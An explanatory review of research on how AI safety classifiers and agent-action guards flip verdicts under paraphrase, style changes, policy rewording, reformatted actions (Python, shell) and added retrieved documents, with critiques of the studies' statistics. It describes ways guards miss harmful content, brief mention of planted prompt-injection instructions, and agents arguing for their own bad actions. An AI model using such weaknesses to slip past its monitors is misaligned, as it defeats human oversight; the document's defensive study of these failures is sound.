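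It may also be possible to detect a misunderstood word before it affects the verdict. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* found that a simple linear calculation on a model's early layers can indicate whether the model has put a split word back together, and suggests using this to flag failures while the model is still running. A guard model could send flagged messages to a slower, more careful classifier, much as Kramár and colleagues do with borderline scores. This would catch some confident mistakes that a check for borderline scores misses, because a model that has failed to recognize the one harmful word in a message may give the message a clearly safe score.

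## Rewording: flips under paraphrase, and training for consistency

Correcting the spelling doesn't help when someone rewords a message. A paraphrase may share almost no tokens with the original, so the classifier has to recognize that both should get the same verdict. Pinneri and Louizos, two researchers at Qualcomm, tested six guard models in November 2025 and found that paraphrasing could flip even confident verdicts, although the language models behind them handle paraphrases well in other tasks. They then tried to eliminate the flips through training.

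### Six guard models and reworded answers

The researchers started with prompts from ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset for research on hate speech. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 with four billion parameters, answered each prompt and then reworded its answer in various ways. The same model discarded any rewordings it judged to differ in meaning. Guard models then scored every version, using a smaller and a larger model from each of three families, Meta's Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma.

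On this scale, 1 means safe and 0 means unsafe, the reverse of the scores described earlier. An answer passes if it scores at least 0.5. Pinneri and Louizos sorted the original answers into three bands by score: confidently unsafe (up to 0.25), ambiguous (between 0.25 and 0.75) and confidently safe (0.75 and above). The table gives the set flip rate in each band.

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
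|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50% | 83% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75% | 77% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60% | 24% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 36% | 49% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 39% | 50% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53% | 51% | 0.49% |

Frequent flips are unsurprising in the ambiguous band. Flips in the confidently unsafe band, where a score has to move by at least 1.1 units of log-odds to flip, are more worrying because each one lets a harmful answer through if the original verdict was right.

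### How many answers the percentages describe

Pinneri and Louizos don't report how many rewordings each answer had, so their set flip rates aren't comparable with those of other studies. They also don't report how many answers were in each band, but the percentages give some indication of size. One rate in the confidently safe band was 0.06%, which is possible only with at least 1,500 answers. In the confidently unsafe band, three of the unrounded rates were exactly 50%, 60% and 75%, which is typical of small groups.

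For the larger Llama Guard 3, the researchers also give a set flip rate of 59.09% for originals below 0.5 and 0.54% for the others. Thirteen flips among 22 originals and 11 among 2,028 would produce these figures. Other counts would fit too, but if these are right, the overall set flip rate was 24 in 2,050, or 1.2%. The 50% for confidently unsafe answers would then come from at most 18 answers, and a 50% rate in a sample of 18 is compatible with a true rate of about 29% to 71%.

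Some of the rewordings probably also changed the original meaning. In the example that opens the paper, a guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." a score of 0.41. Pinneri and Louizos call the two sentences semantically equivalent, but only the second implies that the conversation was unsafe. Both should still get the same label, because both are refusals and neither could hurt anyone, so the flip is a real error. But it doesn't show that the model ignores meaning. The model may have reacted to the extra information, or just to the word "unsafe".

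Other rewordings may also have changed the meaning, so some of the measured flips may be correct. The researchers tested Qwen's judgment on 1,379 pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. Of the pairs that Qwen accepted as equivalent, 64% had a human rating of at least 4 out of 5. Counting only the judgments in which Qwen was at least 98% confident raised this to 92%, but missed more than nine in ten of the equivalent pairs.

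A smaller test avoids this problem. Pinneri and Louizos used hand-written refusals that they had checked themselves, and scored each one as the answer to many different prompts. The larger Llama Guard 3 gave "Let's move on to another topic, shall we?" an average score of 0.96, but with one prompt it scored this sentence 0.98 lower than a standard refusal, which puts it close to 0. The researchers expect a guard model to judge only the answer, and changing the subject is harmless whatever the user asked. A refusal worded almost like the standard one always scored within 0.04 of it. This is better evidence of sensitivity to wording than the percentages above, although it covers only one kind of answer.

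### Training a model to agree with itself

Pinneri and Louizos's training method needs no human labels. It picks one target score for an answer and its rewordings, then trains the guard model to give them all that score.

To pick the target, the program first converts the model's scores to log-odds. It then checks whether the scores are skewed, using the three quartiles Q1, Q2 and Q3, which divide the sorted values into four equal parts:

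skewness = (Q3 + Q1 − 2 × Q2) / (Q3 − Q1)

The result is positive (a right skew) when the model scores a few rewordings as much safer than the rest. The target is then the 25th percentile of the scores, near the less safe end. When the model scores a few rewordings as much less safe than the rest, the skew is to the left and the target is the 75th percentile. For a roughly symmetric group, the target is the 40th percentile, slightly on the cautious side of the middle.

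For example, a group might have safety scores of 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.80 and 0.95. The log-odds are −0.85, −0.62, −0.41, 1.39 and 2.94. The quartiles are the second, third and fourth of these values, so the skewness is (1.39 − 0.62 + 0.81) / (1.39 + 0.62), or about 0.79. This is a strong skew to the right, so the target is the 25th percentile, 0.35.

Training then minimizes the average distance between the scores p₁, …, pₙ and the target t:

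loss = (|p₁ − t| + … + |pₙ − t|) / n

In the example, the distances are 0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.45 and 0.60, so the loss is 0.23. Reducing the loss pulls the scores of 0.80 and 0.95 down towards 0.35, and once they fall below 0.5 the whole group counts as unsafe. Pinneri and Louizos train only a small set of weights added to the guard model, so the training fits on a single graphics processor.

If the training target were a plain average, it would be 0.56 in this example, which is on the safe side of the 0.5 threshold even though three of the five scores are unsafe. Training would then raise those three scores, and the model would become consistent by rating every version as safe. This can happen often, because guard models rate most of these answers as safe, and a few scores close to 1 are enough to lift an average above 0.5.

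Pinneri and Louizos saw roughly this when they trained the models on averages. The set flip rate in the ambiguous band fell to 14% for the larger models and 3% for the smaller ones, well below the 29% and 32% for the skew-based target. But some models no longer gave any confidently unsafe answers, and accuracy fell slightly. Using the median as the target also lowered accuracy, and only the skew-based target raised it.

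The rule, which the researchers call conservative, favours caution only when the scores are skewed to the right or not skewed. With scores of 0.05, 0.20, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70, the mirror image of the first example, the target is 0.65. If the answer is harmful, the model was right about the two wordings with low scores, and training teaches it to miss the harm in all five. The rule broadly follows the majority of the model's own scores, so it can spread the model's mistakes as easily as correct them.

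### What the training changed

The next table shows each model before and after training with the skew-based target. It gives set flip rates for ordinary rewordings, split at the threshold. Accuracy is the share of correct verdicts on BeaverTails, a benchmark of answers that people labeled safe or unsafe.

| Guard model | Flips, originals below 0.5 | Flips, originals at 0.5 or above | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
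| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 59% → 50% | 0.5% → 1.6% | 72.5% → 74.5% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 79% → 37% | 1.3% → 2.9% | 68.7% → 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 80% → 65% | 1.5% → 2.3% | 80.8% → 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 67% → 47% | 4.3% → 3.6% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 59% → 36% | 1.1% → 1.8% | 47.7% → 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 64% → 34% | 0.8% → 3.6% | 48.0% → 49.1% |

Originals on the unsafe side flipped less often after training in all six models, but originals on the safe side flipped more often in five. Pinneri and Louizos report an overall reduction of about 58%. That figure gives the three confidence bands equal weight, so a band with perhaps 18 answers counts as much as one with about 2,000. Some of the published averages also don't match the rates they are meant to summarize. For example, the larger Granite Guardian's three bands average 5.3% after training,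 but the paper gives 9.1%.

The total number of flips may not even have gone down. After training, the larger Llama Guard 3 had a set flip rate of 1.6% on the safe side and 50% on the unsafe side, so its overall rate was at least 1.6%. Before training, the overall rate was about 1.2%, if the counts above are right. Training could have lowered the overall rate only if more than about 1.8% of the originals scored below 0.5 before training.

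Flip rates before and after training are also hard to compare because each model's own scores decide which answers belong to which band, so training moves answers between bands as well as changing how often they flip. For the smaller Llama Guard 3, the rate of 79.49% before training is possible with as few as 39 originals below 0.5, while the rate of 36.78% after training requires at least 87. The model may therefore have started to call more of the originals unsafe, in which case the two percentages describe different groups of answers.

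A general shift towards "unsafe" might also explain part of the gain in accuracy, which averaged 1.6 percentage points. Lowering every safety score a little would change some verdicts, and it would raise accuracy for a model that had been passing too many harmful answers. Pinneri and Louizos argue that the gain shows a change in what the models have learned, because adjusting their confidence couldn't change any verdict, but that is true only of an adjustment that moves no score across 0.5. Running the original models with a stricter threshold would show how much of the gain comes from the shift alone. The question hardly matters for ShieldGemma, because its accuracy stayed below 50%, worse than tossing a coin.

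One of the paper's examples shows both effects. Before training, the larger Llama Guard 3 gave "Don't let anyone in." a score of 0.21 and "Prevent any unauthorized access." a score of 0.90. After training, the scores were 0.12 and 0.44, so the model now labels both sentences "unsafe". The second sentence is ordinary security advice in most conversations, and it doesn't mean quite the same as the first.

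### Styles that the models had not seen

A model might become consistent only for the kind of rewording used in training. To test this, Pinneri and Louizos had answers rewritten as Shakespearean English, legal jargon, melodrama and pirate talk. These styles caused far more flips than ordinary rewording did, even for answers that a model had confidently rated as safe. For those answers, the smaller Granite Guardian had a set flip rate of 49.4% before consistency training, compared with 0.8% for ordinary rewordings. Some of these flips may be justified, since melodrama can turn a mild remark into something closer to a threat.

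Pinneri and Louizos conclude that the gains from training carry over to the new styles. For originals that the models had confidently rated as unsafe, the set flip rate did fall in all six models. In the confidently safe band, the results were mixed:

| Guard model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 13.3% | 17.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 18.9% | 26.9% |
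| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 49.4% | 30.3% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 9.7% | 4.0% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 11.5% | 10.2% |

After training, three of the six models got worse in the band that contains most of the answers. If the original verdicts were right, the trained versions of those three would block more harmless text from people who write in an unusual style.

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, 2025) reports the opposite error, in which safety judges miss harmful answers. Changes such as the style of an AI system's output could raise the share of harmful answers missed by as much as 24 percentage points on the same dataset. A change of style can therefore push verdicts in either direction, so a test needs both harmful and harmless texts to catch both errors.

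### Calibration and consistency

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence, about 90% should be correct. Pinneri and Louizos measured the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

calibration error = Σ (share of predictions in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

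If a model is 90% confident about 100 answers but gets only 70 right, the gap for that group is 0.20. A calibration error of 0 means that confidence and accuracy match in every group.

The training also changed the models' calibration, though the researchers hadn't trained for that. Calibration error fell from 0.283 to 0.185 in the smaller Llama Guard 3 model and from 0.256 to 0.183 in the larger one. It fell by about a tenth in the two ShieldGemma models, which remained very badly calibrated, with errors above 0.42. It rose in both Granite Guardian models, from 0.047 to 0.089 in the smaller one and from 0.087 to 0.127 in the larger one. The abstract reports improvements of up to 40%, but the largest in the published results is about 35%.

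The models that started with large errors improved, and the two that started with good calibration got worse. This would make sense if the training mainly pulled extreme scores towards the middle, which would help an overconfident model and harm one whose confidence was already about right.

Pinneri and Louizos also claim the reverse, that better calibration makes a model more consistent. They recalibrated the untrained models with temperature scaling, which divides all log-odds by a constant. For the larger ShieldGemma, the set flip rate in the ambiguous band fell from 50% to 3%. But temperature scaling can't change any verdict at a threshold of 0.5, and they confirm in an appendix that the flip rates on each side of the threshold stayed exactly the same.

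The drop comes from answers changing bands. For this model, the constant was 5, which moves a safety score of 0.95 to 0.64. Any answer that had scored between 0.75 and about 0.996 moved from the confidently safe band to the ambiguous one. Most of these answers were steady, so adding them lowered the share of flips in the ambiguous band. Recalibrating a guard model this way gives more accurate confidence scores, which helps a developer decide which messages to pass to a second check, but it doesn't reduce the number of flips.

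### Rewording the request or the policy

The experiments so far changed the text that the classifier was judging. A guard model often reads other text too, such as the user's request or the policy, which someone can reword without changing the item being judged. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested this with guards that decide before each action whether an AI agent may carry it out. The study is mainly about translation, but it used English rewordings as a comparison.

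The researchers took 1,220 labeled actions that followed from 58 user instructions, and reworded only the instructions, in six ways. One version contained typing errors. A language model wrote four others, which swapped words, shortened the instruction, made it long and polite, or made it casual. A person wrote the sixth. As a placebo, they also added a trailing space and removed double spaces.

Studies without a placebo comparison can mistake noise for sensitivity to wording. GLM 5.2, a large general-purpose model, gave a different verdict for 6.1% of pairs after the placebo change and for 5.7% to 6.4% after the rewordings. Without the placebo, rewording would have appeared to change about 6% of its verdicts, though almost all of those changes were noise.

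Demirkiran and Ernstberger subtracted the placebo rate from each model's pair flip rate and averaged the result over the six rewordings. No general-purpose model had an excess rate above 1.4 percentage points. Guard models trained specifically to judge agents did no better, with excess rates of 3.5 points for ShieldAgent, 1.8 for AgentDoG, 1.4 for TS-Guard and 1.3 for Safiron. Tone had a larger effect on errors in a few small models. Long, polite instructions lowered the false-positive rate of Nemotron 3 Nano 4B by 4.8 points but raised that of Qwen 3.5 9B by 3.0 points.

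These rates are much lower than the 50% and 83% for Llama Guard 3, but they measure something different. They are pair flip rates over all items, the judged action never changed, and the guard could often infer the user's aim from the agent's earlier steps. Gemini 3.8 Flash flipped on none of the rewordings, but it also gave the same verdicts when the researchers removed the instruction altogether. It didn't need the instruction in this test, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how it handles paraphrases.

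Rewording the policy had a larger effect in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, which tested four small commercial language models as guard models that judge records of agents' behavior. Three people confirmed that the rewritten policies had the same force, scope and exceptions as the original. The rewrites still flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts, on top of the share that flipped when the same prompt was run again. For three of the four models, the most disruptive edit moved the exceptions from the middle of the rules to a separate section at the start.

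The models did follow the content of the policy. Replacing a strict version with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe. But 18% to 43% of all flips occurred in unambiguous cases after equivalent rewrites. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no excess flips after equivalent rewrites. With the smaller models, a developer who tidies up a policy's wording may unintentionally change verdicts, even if users' messages stay the same.

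### Four commercial moderation services

Researchers can't retrain or inspect a commercial service, but they can send it a text and a rewording of that text and compare the verdicts. In *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, Achara and Chhabra (2025) did this with OpenAI's moderation service, Jigsaw's Perspective, Google Cloud's text moderation, and Clarifai's text moderation model. They reworded inputs either by back-translation (translating a text into another language and back again) or by having OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrite them.

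They measured robustness by the net change in the share of inputs that a service flagged. The pair flip rate is at least as large as this change and can be much larger. If rewording flips 30 of 1,000 inputs from allowed to blocked and another 30 from blocked to allowed, the pair flip rate is 6% but the net change is zero.

The net change can also make a service look worse than it is. Achara and Chhabra checked some of the reworded texts by hand and found that 19 of 200 harmful inputs had become harmless in one check, and 16 of 100 in another. A perfect classifier would have stopped flagging those inputs, so a service's share of flagged harmful inputs could have fallen by 9.5 or 16 percentage points without any mistakes. Ranking the four services by robustness would require leaving out the inputs whose meaning changed and counting flips in each direction separately.

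Researchers can no longer repeat the whole study, covering all four services, with better measures. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut down the moderation model that the study had tested, effective October 27, 2025, and recommended a newer one. It also set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which wrote the rewordings, so that model is no longer available either.

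Clarifai's *Decommission legacy models* lists the tested model among those the company planned to close to public requests at the end of 2025. The rest of its services closed on July 17, 2026, according to *Top Clarifai Alternatives in 2026* (2026), a guide by its competitor Ximilar. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the cloud company Nebius was building Clarifai's technology into its own platform.

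Jigsaw's Perspective API will run only until December 31, 2026. In *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw explains that demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen. It won't help customers move to another one. Many studies, including the HateCheck tests of misspellings, have used Perspective to measure toxic language. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out that the closure makes such results impossible to reproduce, and that unannounced updates had already made them hard to compare over time.

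Google Cloud's text moderation service appears to be the only one of the four with no announced end date. *Moderate text* still gave developers a working address for it in August 2026. From January 2027, a researcher could send the old inputs to that service and to OpenAI's newer model, but could not tell whether a different result came from better handling of paraphrases or some other change to the model.

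## The same action in a different format, and the same text with documents added

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. An agent that makes a mistake or is hijacked can delete files or send private data to a stranger, so developers now run safety classifiers on agents' actions as well as on messages. A classifier for actions reads the user's request, the agent's earlier steps and the action it proposes.

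Guards that check agents' actions became common in 2026. OpenAI gave its coding agent, Codex, a second model that approves or denies any action outside a restricted area of the computer, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues describe in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026). In August, Anthropic made a similar check the default for most subscribers to its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a trial in which 1,053 paid testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, while the classifier stopped 89% of the same commands.

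An agent can write the same action in several formats. The table shows an invented hotel booking.

| Format | The action as the guard sees it |
|---|---|
| Structured record | tool: `reserve_hotel`; arguments: `{"hotel": "Riverside", "nights": 2}` |
| Python | `reserve_hotel(hotel="Riverside", nights=2)` |
| Shell command | `reserve_hotel --hotel Riverside --nights 2` |
| Prose | I will now book a room at the Riverside for 2 nights. |

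Researchers have mostly trained and tested guards on structured records, but coding agents do most of their work through one or two general tools that run whatever code they receive. The record names only the general tool, and an action such as a booking appears as a string inside it.

### Rewriting actions without changing them

Demirkiran and Ernstberger built *ToolRosetta* to test whether a guard's verdict on an action changes when the action is written in a different format. They took their actions from TS-Bench, a collection of agents' steps that Mou, Xue and colleagues published in *ToolSafe* (2026) with a safety label for each step. The main test used TS-Bench's 1,220 steps from AgentDojo, of which 868 are harmless, and its 718 steps from AgentHarm, of which 206 are harmless. In the AgentDojo steps, users ask for ordinary things, but an attacker may have planted instructions in material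 that the agent reads. In the AgentHarm steps, many of the users' requests are themselves malicious.

A program rewrote each action as Python and as a shell command. A parser, which breaks code into its parts, then recovered the tool and its arguments from each new version. All 6,764 actions that the researchers could rewrite matched the originals exactly. The action and its correct label therefore stay the same, whereas the paraphrase studies could not rule out changes of meaning. Only the prose version was written by a language model.

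Demirkiran and Ernstberger used two placebo changes. One added a trailing space. The other left the action unchanged but added the definition of a code-running tool to the agent's list of tools, because the Python version needs such a tool. As in their test of reworded instructions, they subtracted the placebo flips from each pair flip rate.

The eleven guards cover ten different models, because Gemini 3.8 Flash is counted twice, once with the user's request hidden. The first five in the table are specialized guards for agents, and the rest are general-purpose models instructed to act as guards. All figures are for AgentDojo. The last three columns give changes in percentage points.

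| Guard | False-positive rate, original | Change in false-positive rate, Python | Change in false-positive rate, shell | Change in recall, shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 16% | +5.1 | +47.1 | +34.9 |
| AgentDoG | 63% | +18.7 | +29.8 | 0.0 |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | +13.4 | +26.8 | +6.2 |
| TS-Guard | 8% | +5.3 | +21.2 | +6.6 |
| StepGuard | 4% | +0.9 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | 0.0 | +2.5 | +0.3 |
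| Llama 4 Maverick | 28% | +0.8 | +1.5 | +1.7 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 34% | +0.6 | +1.2 | +0.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 35% | −0.7 | −0.8 | 0.0 |

When the agent wrote its actions as shell commands, the share of harmless actions blocked rose by 21 to 47 percentage points for four of the five specialized guards. The general-purpose models' results hardly changed. Gemini's verdict on each AgentDojo action was the same in all three formats. Across both collections, the error rates of the two frontier models, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 5, changed by at most 3.4 percentage points. The largest change was in Gemini's false-positive rate on AgentHarm and amounts to seven harmless actions.

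Qwen's results barely changed with the format, but it blocked about a third of the harmless AgentDojo actions in every version. Nemotron, the least accurate general-purpose guard on AgentHarm, became more permissive there in shell form. Its false-positive rate fell by 5.8 points, with no clear change in recall.

Prose looks least like the records TS-Guard was trained on, yet it changed TS-Guard's verdicts much less than shell commands did. On AgentDojo, prose flipped 2.2 percentage points more verdicts than the placebo, compared with 15.6 for shell commands, and left the false-positive rate unchanged. Unfamiliar formatting therefore can't fully explain the effect of shell commands. The presence of a code-running tool can't either, since the Python version also uses one and had a quarter of the shell version's effect on false positives.

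### More caution or worse judgment

TS-Guard blocked 196 harmless AgentDojo actions in shell form that it had allowed as structured records. Its false-positive rate rose from 7.8% to 29%, and its recall rose from about 88% to 95%. These increases might suggest that the change in format only had the effect of lowering the guard's threshold.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger argue that it had become worse at telling harmful actions from harmless ones. They point to balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the two kinds of action:

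balanced accuracy = (recall + 1 − false-positive rate) / 2

This fell from 0.903 to 0.829 because recall rose by only 6.6 points while the false positive rate rose by 21.2. TS-Guard caught about 23 more harmful actions and blocked about 184 more harmless ones, after subtracting the few verdicts that changed the other way.

The fall in balanced accuracy doesn't by itself show that TS-Guard became worse at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, because lowering a well-chosen threshold also reduces balanced accuracy. A fairer test compares its recall in the two formats at the same false-positive rate, 29%. If its scores for harmful and harmless actions follow normal distributions with the same spread, its error rates in the original format imply a recall of about 98% at that rate. Its recall in shell form was only 95%. On this assumption, the guard's greater tendency to block actions explains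 most of the fall, but it also lost some of its ability to discriminate, so raising the threshold would reverse only part of the fall.

On ASB, another part of TS-Bench, TS-Guard's false-positive rate rose by 37.8 points when the actions were written as shell commands, while its recall rose by only 1.5 points. TS-Guard's training data included other sections of ASB, so familiar subject matter did not prevent the increase in false positives.

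A rise this large would matter in a product. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. An agent that did nothing wrong would reach twenty blocks after about 256 checked actions at TS-Guard's original false-positive rate, but after about 69 at its rate for shell commands.

The results for Safiron, AgentDoG and ShieldAgent are harder to interpret. The researchers had to adapt all three to judge single actions, and AgentDoG and ShieldAgent normally judge complete records of an agent's work. All three did badly even in the original format. AgentDoG blocked 63% of harmless AgentDojo actions. Safiron's balanced accuracy was 0.574, where chance is 0.5, and it fell to about 0.51 in shell form. These results show that format can change a guard's verdicts a lot, but not how a guard well suited to the task would behave. Only TS-Guard and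 StepGuard were designed to judge single steps, and the change of format shifted the verdicts of just one of them.

The study has other limits. Each guard ran only once per condition, and models accessed through a company's service can give different answers to the same input, so small differences mean little even after subtracting the placebo. Two more models, GLM 5.2 and gpt-oss-120b, were so noisy that the researchers left them out of the main comparison. They also tried only one way of writing each format, although real agents write shell commands in many styles, and they invented the definitions for the code-running tools.

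### Why StepGuard may have held steady

The training data described in *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) may explain the classifier's stability. A program writes a record of an agent's work leading up to one unsafe action. It then keeps everything before that action and writes two other continuations, one in which the agent declines to take the risky step and one in which it notices the risk and finishes the task safely. A fourth record uses the same tools for an innocent purpose.

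A guard can't tell these cases apart by the earlier steps, which are identical in the first three, or by the tool names, which also appear in the innocent record. Zheng and colleagues included the fourth record so that the guard would not treat the use of a particular tool as a sign of danger. Without such examples, a guard might learn that running shell commands is suspicious in itself.

This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it by training the same model with and without those records and then changing the format. Demirkiran and Ernstberger say that five guards are too few to identify the property that matters. Their results do count against two simpler explanations, which are that StepGuard is small (four billion parameters) and that it receives each action as a parsed record instead of free text. AgentDoG shares both properties, yet its false-positive rate rose by 29.8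 points.

StepGuard was also less steady on AgentHarm than the adjusted figures suggest. In shell form, 10.5% of its verdicts there flipped, and 6.9 points of that came from the placebo, which only adds the definition of a tool the agent didn't use. The flips nearly canceled out, and both error rates moved by only half a point. Subtracting the placebo isolates the effect of the format, but a developer who switches an agent to code also adds the tool, and would see all the flips.

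### Removing the agent's reasoning

Before acting, many agents write a sentence or two about what they intend to do. Demirkiran and Ernstberger also tested the guards with this text removed and the action left in its original format. For most of the general-purpose models, removing the text flipped more verdicts than converting the action to Python or shell did.

Removing the agent's reasoning affected guards differently. Claude's false-positive rate on AgentDojo fell by 3.2 points, with no clear change in recall. The agent's reasoning there often repeats the attacker's planted instruction, so a guard that reads it may block a harmless action because of the alarming words next to it. Other guards had relied on the reasoning to recognize harmless actions, and removing it raised false-positive rates by 3.6 points for Llama 4 Maverick, 5.0 for Nemotron and 11.9 for AgentDoG. StepGuard's verdicts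 on AgentDojo did not change beyond the placebo rate.

On AgentHarm, Gemini caught 83% of harmful actions when it was shown the user's request and 76% when it wasn't. Removing the agent's reasoning as well lowered recall by another 4.4 points (95% interval 0.9 to 8.4), but removing the reasoning caused no loss when the request was present. Gemini therefore seems able to infer the intent of an action from either text, and to need the reasoning mainly when the request is missing. This narrower conclusion fits the results better than Demirkiran and Ernstberger's, which is that the guard reads intent from the agent's reasoning. They ran this control only on Gemini, so it can't explain how the specialized guards behave.

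An agent's reasoning can mislead a classifier, because the agent can argue for its own bad decision. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that, for this reason, the classifier in Claude Code sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not what the agent writes about them. In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's messages and the tools' results made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. The classifier caught the most when it saw only the actions, but it then blocked things the user had plainly asked for. This agrees with the Gemini result that the request carries information about intent that the action alone lacks.

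### Restoring the original format

A program can reverse the Python and shell versions because a program made them, which isn't true of paraphrases. Demirkiran and Ernstberger wrote a parser of about forty lines that turns each version back into the original record before it reaches the guard. Since the guard then receives the original record, the shift of 21 to 47 points disappears without retraining.

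Using a parser to restore the original record works by construction, but only where the rewriting is reversible. Each rewritten action was a single call with its values written out in full, but a real agent may write a loop that deletes every file matching a pattern, or download a script and run it. Such code has no single original record to restore, and its effect may depend on files the parser can't access. The parser can't reverse the prose version either, though prose caused few flips.

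*ToolRosetta* presents the parser as a practical form of a principle from *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026), that an action should be judged by its effect and not its wording. That paper argues that reflexes tuned to surface cues block harmless actions and miss dangerous ones that lack the expected cues. The parser handles only the simplest cases of judging by effect.

LM Studio's *How Auto Review works in Bionic* describes a program that parses a shell command into a tree and works out what the command can do. If the command is definitely safe, it runs at once, and otherwise a language model reviews it. Code that the program can't resolve therefore gets a slower check instead of an automatic block. Anthropic similarly instructs its classifier to look inside wrappers. If an agent writes code to a file and then runs the file, the classifier has to judge the code, and it treats a chain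 of joined commands as one action. This classifier is a language model that has to interpret the commands without a parser, so it may misread some.

Training on several formats is another option. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) presented each of 1,000 safety cases as a prompt, an answer, a conversation, a record of one agent's work and a record of several agents working together. They trained a guard model with 0.6 billion parameters to classify each version. A second training objective made the model's internal representations of the same case more similar across versions when those versions had the same label, and made its representations of different cases less similar.

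Before this training, the model's F1 was 9.8 out of 100 on ATBench, a test of agents' records. Llama Guard 3, trained on prompts and answers, scored 7.3. Ordinary training on the new examples raised the small model's score to 46.7, and the full method, which also adjusts the model's confidence, raised it to 66.4. Its F1 on ordinary prompts and answers fell by only 0.35 points on average. Unlike Pinneri and Louizos's consistency training, which spreads the model's existing verdict to every version, this method uses labels. The gain may come as much from the model getting better at classifying agents' behavior as from invariance to format, because a prompt and an agent's record contain different evidence and F1 doesn't measure how often verdicts change between formats.

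### Adding retrieved documents

Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection of documents for the best matches to a user's question and gives them to the language model along with the question. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, found that RAG can lead even a safe model with safe documents to produce unsafe text. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, asked whether it also disrupts the guard models that check such applications.

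A flip here means that the guard's verdict changes when documents are added. A prompt filter judges the user's question both alone and with the documents attached. For an output filter, the documents are also added to the question, but the answer being judged stays the same. Each original has one variant, so the flip rate is a pair flip rate.

The researchers used 6,795 harmful questions from seven existing collections and attached the five best-matching passages from English Wikipedia to each. Eight language models wrote 54,179 answers. The guards were Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, and two general-purpose OpenAI models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, which were instructed to act as guards.

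When documents were added, the five guards, used as prompt filters, changed their verdicts on 10.9% of questions on average, with rates from 3% to 24%. About 72% of these flips turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and the share of harmful questions missed rose by 7.3 points on average. Llama Guard 4 did worst, with the 24% flip rate. About nine in ten of its flips were new misses and the rest were new catches, so its recall fell by roughly 19 points.

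As output filters, the guards changed their verdicts on 8.4% of answers on average, ranging from 5% to 15%. The answers had no labels, so the researchers checked 150 of these changes by hand and judged that 64% went from right to wrong. A guard's steadiness in one role did not reliably predict its steadiness in the other. GPT-oss-20B was the second steadiest prompt filter but the least steady output filter. Llama Guard 4 was the least steady of the three Llama Guards as a prompt filter but the steadiest of them as an output filter.

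She and colleagues then varied the documents, the questions and the models that wrote the answers:

- **Number of documents.** A single document already caused many flips, and more documents added few. GPT-oss-20B's flip rate as an output filter was 12.4% with one document and 15.5% with eight.
- **Relevance.** Random Wikipedia passages caused somewhat fewer flips than relevant ones in most cases, but as a prompt filter Llama Guard 4 flipped more often with random passages.
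- **Search method.** A different search program lowered most flip rates without removing the problem.
- **Source of the answers.** Answers from one model, Gemma 7B, gave Llama Guard 2 and 4 their lowest flip rates and GPT-oss-20B its highest.
- **Harmless questions.** On 1,569 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, the prompt filters flipped about 14% of the time, but only a third of those flips were from right to wrong.

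In the last result, the documents made prompt filters miss more harmful questions and block fewer harmless ones, which on the whole pushed verdicts towards "safe". She and colleagues suggest that guards may associate encyclopedia text with harmless content, or may fall back on "safe" when input is complicated. Output filters did not show the same one-way shift. Of 200 changed verdicts that the researchers checked by hand, including some for harmless questions, 46.5% went from safe to unsafe.

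The study had no placebo, so some of the flips may be noise. The documents were also placed in a template with an instruction to answer using both the model's own knowledge and the documents. Testing the template without documents would show how many flips the template alone causes, much as adding an unused tool did in *ToolRosetta*.

### Surface form or context

Adding documents changes the context, as removing the agent's reasoning did, so it is not strictly a change of surface form. Five passages from Wikipedia add information, whereas a shell command contains the same information as the record it replaces. Whether the correct verdict stays the same when documents are added depends on what the guard has to judge.

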